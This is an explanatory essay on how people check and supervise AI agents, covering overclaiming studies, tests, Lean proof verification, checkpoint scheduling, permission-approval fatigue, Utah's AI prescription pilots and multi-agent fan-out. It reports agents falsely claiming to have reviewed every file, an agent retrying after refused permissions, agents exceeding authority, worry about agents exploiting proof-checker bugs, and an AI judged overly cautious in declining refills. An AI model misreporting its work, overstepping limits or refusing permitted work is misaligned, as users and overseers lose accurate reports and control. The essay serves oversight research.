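The quickest way to check an agent's work is to ask what it did, and the agent usually reports this unprompted in its final message. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports are true in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents collections of files to review, such as a billing service to audit for security problems or a software team's backlog to turn into a plan. Each collection was small enough for every model to read in full. They then compared the agent's final report with a record of everything it had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

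The September 2026 study covered twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in another 213, and admitted it in the other 152. So when the agent didn't mention a gap, it had read something from every file at most 37% of the time.

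The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not reliably better at disclosing gaps in their reviews. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade agents to divide the review among subagents, which are additional agents that the main one directs. Using subagents made complete reviews more common, but when a review was still incomplete, the report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

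The misleading reports also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that had read something from every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. If the system that grades a model during training receives only a convincing final report, it may reward claiming to have finished the work as much as finishing it. They didn't test this explanation. Their rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because they designed five demanding scenarios after simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A language model classified the reports, although software determined which files the agents had read.

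Even an honest summary is weak evidence, because it comes from the same system as the error. An agent that has no information about the returns won't mention them in its summary. A log kept by the surrounding software is better evidence. A short program could use the log to list every data file the agent never opened, and the analyst could read that list in a few seconds. The list would not show whether the agent had used the other files correctly.

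### What tests can and cannot replace

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Writing good tests takes time, but a programmer can then rerun them in seconds after every change. This is particularly useful after repairs, which would otherwise require reviewing everything again.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. All 43 silent errors that participants failed to fix in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed the supplied tests. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't check whether the program ignored capitalization, tested this, and found that the code failed.

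If the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. An agent that ignores refunds may write a test whose expected total also ignores them, and the code will pass. Wang and colleagues point out that the user then has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted, in addition to checking the code. The agent may also write more code than necessary, which gives her more to check. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Wang and colleagues found that agents' successful repairs were consistently longer than the reference solutions. The models they compared included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

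Tests help most when there is already something that gives the right answers. When a program is rewritten in another programming language, for example, people can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes such a project. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. One engineer supervising Claude moved it to the language Rust in 11 days. That is about 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day, far more than one person could review.

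GitHub did a similar rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At this scale, people can read only part of the code and have to judge the rest by how it behaves. They can compare its behavior with the old program's, but a difference shows up only if someone tries an input that triggers it, and a faithful copy will repeat any mistakes in the old program.

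### A proof too long to read

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, and a computer can check it. In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by the rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and its kernel is the small program that checks whether a proof is valid.

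On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 eight-hour days to read at one line per second. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file, which several independent checkers then accepted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that one outside checker checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something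 malicious.

They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs, including in Lean's own kernel, as Lean's creator, de Moura, reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). This raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. Even so, he supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker's method cannot accept a false result if standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, whose software is unlikely to have the same fault. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

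None of these programs can check whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians care about. If the code had defined a key term incorrectly, it could have correctly proved a different theorem. But the statement of the hypothesis is short, and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a version that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore only had to judge a few lines and the definitions behind them, while the computer checked the 17 million lines of code.

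The statement does not always match the proof so well. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, examined what that code proved. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

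Most work has no equivalent of Mathlib's vetted statement to check it against. The analyst can write a rule that each store's sales, minus its returns, must match the company's accounts, and a program can apply it to every future report. But she first has to know that returns matter and that the company counts a sale on delivery. If she leaves out something important, the program will approve a wrong report every quarter. A check at the end also comes after the agent has done all the work. If the agent misunderstood the task in the first few minutes, stopping it early would have avoided the wasted work.

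## How often to stop a running agent and check it

Suppose the analyst's agent builds the spring sales report in ten steps. If it opens the wrong file in the second step, the remaining eight steps build on the mistake. An analyst who looks only at the finished report has to work out where it went wrong, and then the agent has to redo nine steps. She could prevent this by approving each step before the next one starts, but she would have to stay with the agent and read ten intermediate results, which may take longer than writing the report herself.

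Occasional errors matter more in longer runs. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any error spoils what follows, only about 35% of ten-step runs succeed. At 99% per step, about 90% succeed.

### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of checkpoints as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet.

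Participants dealt with errors similarly across tasks. They compared the final result with what they had expected (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they checked the steps from the beginning to find the first bad one (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix that step (correction) and waited while it redid the rest of the task (redoing). Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 runs and correction in 33. In two runs, they instead downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed small mistakes by hand. In three runs of a cooking video game, they noticed that something was wrong but overlooked the first error because they expected the agent to fix it later.

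Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take over at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

### The model

The model looks for the checkpoints that minimize the expected time to finish the task correctly. It uses these quantities:

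- c, the time to confirm the result at a checkpoint
- g, the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- k, the time to explain a correction
- w, the time the agent takes to redo one step
- p, the probability that the agent gets a step right if all earlier steps were right

Here p describes a single step, whereas in the break-even formula it described a whole piece of work. All of these can vary from step to step in the model, but the equation is easier to read if they stay constant.

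Suppose the task has N steps and the person knows that everything up to step i is correct. If the next checkpoint comes after step j, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + p^(j − i) · V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) · (1 − p) · [(m − i) · g + k + (j − m + 1) · w + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) for any choice of j. V(N) is zero because the task is then finished.

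The person always spends c on the check. With probability p^(j − i), all the steps since the last checkpoint are right, and the remaining time is V(j). Otherwise, the first error is at some step m. The person inspects steps i + 1 to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Because the new attempt can also fail, only the steps before m are certain to be correct, so the remaining time is V(m − 1). The equation is recursive because the time from one checkpoint depends on the best times from others. It leaves out the time for the agent's first pass, which is the same under any schedule.

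Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards. With one step left, the only option is to check after it. With two steps left, the program compares stopping after the next step with stopping after both, using the value it has just calculated. It continues back to the start of the task, recording the best next checkpoint for each starting point. A 16-step task requires 136 comparisons. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program can recalculate the schedule for the remaining steps. The correction time k doesn't affect the schedule, because someone has to explain each fix no matter when the error is found.

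### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, and each confirmation, each inspected step and each redone step takes one unit of time, ignoring correction time. Each step has a reliability of 0.8. Checking the last step takes one unit, and 20% of the time the check reveals an error. Inspecting and redoing the step then takes two more units, followed by another check that can also reveal an error. The expected time to finish the step is therefore V = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + V), so V = 1.75. Checking after each step repeats this process for both steps, which takes 3.5 units on average.

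Checking only at the end takes one unit if both steps are right. If the first step is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, the person inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task is back at the start. If only the second is wrong (16%), the person inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and one step is left to confirm, which takes 1.75 units on average. The expected total is therefore T = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + T) + 0.16 × (3 + 1.75), which comes to 2.95 units.

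| Reliability per step | Checking each step | Checking only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

Which schedule is better depends on whether reliability is above or below about 0.62. These totals assume that the person keeps the same schedule after an error. In the full model, the person can switch to the better one, which lowers the totals from 3.5 to 3.39 and from 8.5 to 8.25 but doesn't change the ranking.

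The result also depends on how long each confirmation takes. If each took two units instead of one, checking at the end would be better even at a reliability of 0.5, with a total of 11.5 units against 12. The model includes only the time spent looking at the result, but an analyst who has turned to her email while the agent runs also needs time to find her place again after every stop. Her checkpoints should therefore be further apart than the model suggests.

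### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image editing and the cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the task's flow.

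Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. So if the analyst wants to stop her agent only once, she should probably do so soon after it starts, before a misunderstanding has spoiled much work.

The 13.54% is probably too high for the agents that the experiment imitated. Every run in the comparison contained an error, whereas the step reliabilities that the researchers assumed imply that about a third of runs would contain none. In those runs, extra checks only take time. (Errors would also tend to come earlier than in the experiment, which favors intermediate checks, but this is unlikely to make up the whole difference.)

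Most of the time saved was also time spent waiting for the agent. On average, participants spent 32 seconds of each run confirming and 22 seconds diagnosing, and the agent worked for the rest. With intermediate checks, diagnosis time fell by 17%, or about four seconds, while total confirmation time rose. At least 30 of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have come from the agent redoing less work. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would gain much less, and might spend more of their own time on the task.

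The number of stops seems to matter more than their exact placement. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedules with checkpoints placed at random. Very few checks led to a lot of redoing and very many took too long to confirm, but with random checkpoints at the best frequency, the task took only slightly longer than with the model's schedule. Placement should matter more when some steps are much riskier than others. In another simulation, a group of four unreliable steps in the middle of the task received more checkpoints than the steps around it.

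### What the model assumes

The model applies to tasks whose results are clearly right or wrong. It assumes that the user doesn't know the task well enough to guess where the error is, and that an error affects everything after it. But some agents notice and undo their own mistakes, which makes early stops less valuable.

The least realistic assumption is that a check always reveals an error. In the studies of finished work, people missed about half or more of the errors. A missed error is especially harmful at a checkpoint, because the person then treats all the earlier steps as correct and starts looking for the cause of any later problem in the wrong place. But shorter stretches of work are easier to check. Participants in the experiment spent 38% less time on each confirmation when they had intermediate checkpoints, since they had fewer steps to consider.

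The model measures only time, so an unwanted purchase is rated no worse than a badly cropped picture. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

Their figures for agents' accuracy are out of date. They cite success rates of 30% to 60% on long tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and assume each step is 87.5% to 93% reliable. Current agents do much better, and their model places far fewer checkpoints when reliability is higher. For a 16-step image-editing task, it places a checkpoint after nearly every step when reliability is 0.70 or lower, and only one at the end when it is 0.99. But agents also run for much longer now, which means many more steps in which something can go wrong. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a 25-hour run by the coding agent Codex.

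### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also decide for itself when to stop. Most of the agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed paused only when they couldn't continue, such as when they needed a password. A more useful agent would also ask its supervisor about guesses that might be wrong, even when it could continue without an answer.

An agent should ask a question if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time that guess would waste, exceeds the time the question takes. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether to deduct returned goods. If answering takes the analyst two minutes, including the interruption, and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above about 3%. It should not ask what color to make a chart if she can change the color in ten seconds.

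Letting an agent decide when to ask requires it to recognize its own uncertainty. Emami and colleagues also tested this in their experiment with a GPT-5-mini agent, which scored lower when it had to ask before every action. In a third condition, the agent could ask whenever it saw fit. The ten tasks came from AstaBench, a benchmark for research agents, and each required the agent to develop an idea into a finished research report.

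| Condition | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 0 | 0.39 |
| Could ask when it wanted | 1 | 0.36 |
| Had to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When the agent could choose whether to ask questions, it asked only one in ten long tasks. It tended to make assumptions instead, even when important resources were unavailable. This is the experiment's most useful result, although it comes from one small model that newer ones have since surpassed. When the agent had to ask, about 71% of its questions were requests for a judgment on its work, 25% were requests for guidance, such as which of several options the user preferred, and only 4% were requests for a correction.

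The agent got only automatic replies, so the scores don't measure whether asking for help is useful. At most, the drop to 0.24 suggests that constant questions can disrupt an agent's work when the answers contain no information. The drop from 0.39 to 0.36 probably comes from chance or from the longer instructions, since the agent asked no questions in at least nine of the ten tasks. It gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary regardless of questions. A proper test would have knowledgeable people answer the questions and would count the time they spent.

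Questions also can't replace checkpoints. An agent unaware of the company's rule on returns has no reason to ask about it, but the analyst could notice the problem if the agent stopped and showed her the first store's total.

### Approving too readily

Many coding agents also stop to ask permission before running a command or changing a file, which is a form of step-by-step checking. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users turn these requests off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. At five seconds each, 200 requests take about 17 minutes to answer.

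Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention caused by many permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but they need to notice the dangerous requests.

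Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval, and the blog Hyrax reports the figures. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session. Anthropic was replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. But a large advantage for the classifier is plausible, because testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session.

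One likely reason for those early misses, which fatigue doesn't explain, is that the requests leave out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed the command and not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in the script.

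Something similar seems to happen when people review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late assessments of code changes that agents submitted to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they put less effort into comments. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for calendar time, which suggests that it wasn't only because the agents had improved. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better than well-founded trust alone. Approval rates can't show whether the extra approvals let more errors through.

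People seem to pay attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but users can also judge a plan, usually have only one to review, and see it before any work is wasted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often than others do. They appear to have replaced routine approvals with stepping in when something looks wrong.

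Automatic review can also miss problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automatic review systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The study suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on the actions that can't.

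### Checking less as the record grows

A participant in Zhou and colleagues' experiment compared the agent to a new employee, who would have to show intermediate steps at first but only finished work after getting several tasks right. The model can reduce checks in the same way by updating its estimate of p. It starts with an assumed number of successes and failures, then adds each new result. With nine successes and one failure to start, the estimate is 0.9. After 50 more successes and no more failures, it is 59/60, or about 0.98, and the model schedules fewer checks.

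Utah is applying the same idea to medicine. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions loosens oversight in three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as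 planning to review 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a physician.

ABC News reports that to reach the next stage, the company must serve enough patients and have 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but a hundred patients can't establish much. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%.

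Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of reliability, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In the pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended during the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. So some of the apparent errors were disagreements between physicians. But asking for a second opinion only when the first is unfavorable can only raise the agreement rate. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with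 physicians checking the system's decisions.

Checking a small sample helps estimate the error rate but leaves most errors uncaught. Suppose the acne system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong. A 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten errors, so over several months physicians would get a fair idea of the error rate. But each month, about nine of the ten wrong prescriptions would go unreviewed. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream whose effects are easily reversed, but not for a drug that can do serious harm in a single dose.

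The record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Doctronic's physicians judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, and a co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That change may also lead it to approve more prescriptions that it shouldn't, so physicians would have to check it more closely again for a while.

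## Supervising several agents at once

When an agent needs fewer checks, its supervisor has time to supervise a second. While one agent builds the spring report, the analyst could have another compare suppliers' prices and a third update the list of stores. About two decades before people started running several coding agents at once, robotics researchers worked out how to estimate how many machines one person can handle.

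### Neglect time, attention demand and fan-out

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measures of how much attention a robot takes from its user. They are easy to apply to AI agents. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can be left alone before its work falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is the human time or attention it needs each time someone has to deal with it. Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one agent takes up:

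attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents one person can supervise effectively at once, and it is the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE = 1 + NT / IE

Suppose an agent takes 5 minutes of the analyst's time and then works alone for 20. It uses a fifth of her time, so she can supervise five such agents. If each agent needs 10 minutes instead, it uses a third of her time, and she can supervise only three. A car can be left alone for almost no time, so nobody can drive two at once.

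Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to effort, so greater autonomy doesn't always raise it. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so much effort that the user would be worse off. If a new version of the analyst's agent could work alone for 40 minutes instead of 20 but needed 12 minutes of instructions instead of 5, her fan-out would fall from 5 to about 4.3. Olsen and Goodrich also count as interaction the time engineers spend reprogramming a robot. By the same reasoning, an afternoon spent rewriting an agent's standing instructions should count as effort.

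A high fan-out also doesn't guarantee high output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot's neglect time goes up if it drives more slowly. The analyst spends 5 minutes specifying each report and 15 checking it, and the agent runs for 40 minutes in between, so her fan-out is 3. If every report is acceptable, three agents give her three reports an hour. If the agents took 20 minutes instead, her fan-out would fall to 2, but she would still get three reports an hour, because each one takes 20 minutes of her time. With a single 40-minute agent and nothing else to do while it runs, she would get one report an hour, no faster than writing it by hand. Running several agents lets her use the waiting time, but to get more than three reports an hour she has to spend less time on each.

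### Counting active robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), measured fan-out by giving people 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and counting how many were moving on average while they searched a maze for ten targets. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, because some of the paid volunteers in earlier sessions had hardly tried. Fan-out can also be measured by adding robots until people's results stop improving, but they thought this would take too many trials, since each number of robots would have to be tested many times.

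The robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles. The table shows how many of the 18 were active on average.

| Robot | Dense maze (35% obstacles) | Sparser maze (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around what it can see | 5.11 | 9.09 |

All three types had the same controls, so if the fan-out formula is right, directing each type should take about the same effort, and the better robots should gain only by working longer between commands. Olsen and Wood calculated the effort from the fan-out and the time robots stayed active, and found no statistically significant difference between the types. They then repeated the dense maze on a smaller display that forced people to scroll. The smaller display raised the effort by 25% to 46% and reduced the number of active planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97. These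 figures are counts of moving robots, which weren't necessarily searching anywhere useful.

The effort also grew with the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots down, so that people could keep 4.4 of them active instead of 1.6, the calculated effort rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. They suggest this is because someone with several robots has to decide which one needs attention and recall what it was doing, as well as work out what it should do next and give the command. Someone with one robot can skip most of the deciding and recalling. A supervisor who measures the effort with one agent and puts it into the formula will therefore overestimate how many she can handle.

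### Waiting and switching

The formula also assumes that agents need attention one after another, at convenient times. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo report in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that Cummings and colleagues added waiting times to the model, and that Goodrich and colleagues added the burden of switching between robots.

A standard queueing model shows how much waiting matters. Suppose the analyst's agents still take an average of 5 minutes of her time and work alone for an average of 20, but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. An agent that needs her while she is busy with another waits until she is free.

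| Agents | Working at any moment | Average wait for her | Her free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 min | 80% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 min | 45% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.2 min | 20% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 16.3 min | 3% |

With perfect timing, four of her five agents would be working at any moment while she dealt with the fifth. If the timing is random, the average drops to 3.2, even though she has nothing to do a fifth of the time. Going from five agents to eight takes up nearly all her free time and adds less than one working agent on average. That average can't exceed four however many agents she adds, which is the plateau that Olsen and Wood described.

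Switching between agents lowers the fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise at once, even further. If she needs 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, the time she spends on it rises from 5 minutes to 7, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.9 before counting any waiting time.

Whetten and colleagues doubt that supervisors should aim for the maximum. They had 48 people search simulated buildings for explosives, alone or in pairs. With six robots available, people working alone kept 3.5 active, while those in pairs kept 2.2 active each. People in pairs also found fewer bombs each (3.6 against 5), but with such small groups, this could be chance. In a harder version with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. They apparently had spare attention, but the experiment gave them little chance to use it. In the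 researchers' computer simulation, teams with some capacity in reserve could outperform teams at or near their limit.

### When the agents' tasks depend on each other

So far the agents' jobs have been independent. If one agent calculates the sales figures and another writes a commentary on them, a supervisor who corrects the figures also has to work on the commentary. Coordination demand is the share of an agent's neglect time that the supervisor has to spend keeping other agents' work consistent with it. If the figures agent can work alone for 20 minutes, but she needs 12 of those to update the commentary, the coordination demand is 0.6 and she has 8 free minutes instead of 20.

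A simulation with two robots pushing a box down a hallway shows the extreme case. When the 14 participants steered the robots directly, the coordination demand was 1. They had to keep alternating between the robots, and none managed to do any of the matching task meant for their spare moments. The demand fell when they could give each robot a destination and let it drive itself. Demand was higher for a robot paired with a different model than for one paired with the same model.

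In a second simulation, 19 people searched damaged buildings with three robots that drew maps and three that carried cameras. They could mark a victim only in an area that a mapping robot had covered. When the software made each mapping robot follow a camera robot, the camera robots' coordination demand fell sharply. People also found slightly more victims, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Coordination demand did not predict how many victims people found, perhaps because choosing where to search mattered more.

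### Running several coding agents

Most users of coding agents stay well below the numbers in these experiments. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, a vendor's analysis of 30 days of Claude Code usage data, found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once and only 4.7% reached four. Users had more than one session active for just 6.1% of total active time, and even those who had reached four spent over 80% of their time with one. The data omit other companies' tools and any subagents within a session, so they undercount the agents running.

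Enthusiasts run more agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at their own organisation who regularly used several coding agents at the same time. Most ran two to four sessions, and three was the most common number. They started a second agent mainly because they were waiting for the first. One participant who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect", which is an attention demand of 1 in the formula. Others didn't notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, so agents sat in the queue from the table above without the supervisor knowing they were there.

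Short neglect times could explain part of the gap between these groups. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, only one in a thousand Claude Code turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. An agent that stops every few minutes leaves its supervisor little time for another agent. Agents can run for much longer now, so these figures may already be too low.

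METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. While at least one agent was running, six of them averaged 1.05 to 1.52 main agents, and the seventh averaged 2.32. That person often had more than ten terminal windows open and wrote detailed plans and checking instructions beforehand so that agents could sometimes work alone for one to three hours or more.

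Staff who ran more agents had larger estimated time savings, from 2.1 times for the person with the fewest agents to 11.6 times for the person with the most. METR treats these estimates as upper limits and doesn't claim that running more agents caused the difference, since the extra tasks may have been less valuable. The method also favours people with many agents. It counted a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message in it, so half an hour spent silently reading an agent's code could count as no time.

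Better tools can make it easier to keep track of several agents. Long and colleagues built a planning tool and a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting for input, then had 16 developers do short, matched sets of coding tasks with and without them. With the tools, the developers completed 63% more tickets (small assigned jobs) in a given time and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest moment. They found it easier to keep track of the agents, but didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. This fits Olsen and Wood's breakdown of effort. A dashboard helps people decide which agent needs them and recall what it was doing, but they still have to judge its work.

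Practitioners mostly say that reviewing limits how many agents they can supervise. In Gergely's *New trend*, the software engineer Simon Willison calls reviewing the natural bottleneck and describes handling one significant change at a time, with smaller jobs running alongside. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review". Willison (2026) later reported losing track of an entire feature he had built with one of several agents, then recovering it from the session logs.

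Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, reports a personal limit of three or four agents, partly because of a constant background worry about agents left unchecked for a while. Beyond that limit, Osmani writes, people stop reviewing carefully and accept the output, which feels productive. The limit also depends on the work, since two agents on unfamiliar design problems can be more tiring than four on routine conversions. These are individual impressions from people who write about such tools, but the number roughly matches the interviews.

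*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers and then looked for the same patterns in Reddit discussions. Developers there put more effort into planning, turned repeated guidance into reusable files and had agents take over some of the supervising. A reviewing agent saves a developer effort only if she can rely on its review, and agents sometimes claim to have reviewed everything without opening every file.

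Preventing agents from interfering with each other also takes planning. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed tried to separate tasks so that two agents wouldn't change the same code, and worked out which tasks had to wait for others. Long and colleagues cite a study in which tools better at finding these dependencies between tasks roughly doubled the speed of parallel work and raised the share of successful results by 14%.

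### A floor under the coordination cost

If better tools and agents keep reducing the effort, it might seem that one person could eventually supervise any number of agents. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, shows why this may not happen. The paper is an economic model of managers who use AI to coordinate human workers. Each worker takes up a share c of the manager's time:

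c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, γ is how effectively that AI reduces routine work, and f is the floor, the share that AI can't remove. As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and c approaches f. A manager can handle at most 1/c workers, so that maximum approaches 1/f as K grows.

In one of Farach's illustrations, c₀ is 0.3, f is 0.06 and γ is 1. The number of workers a manager can handle then grows as follows:

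| AI used for coordination (K) | With the floor | With no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 336.7 |
| No limit | 16.7 | No limit |

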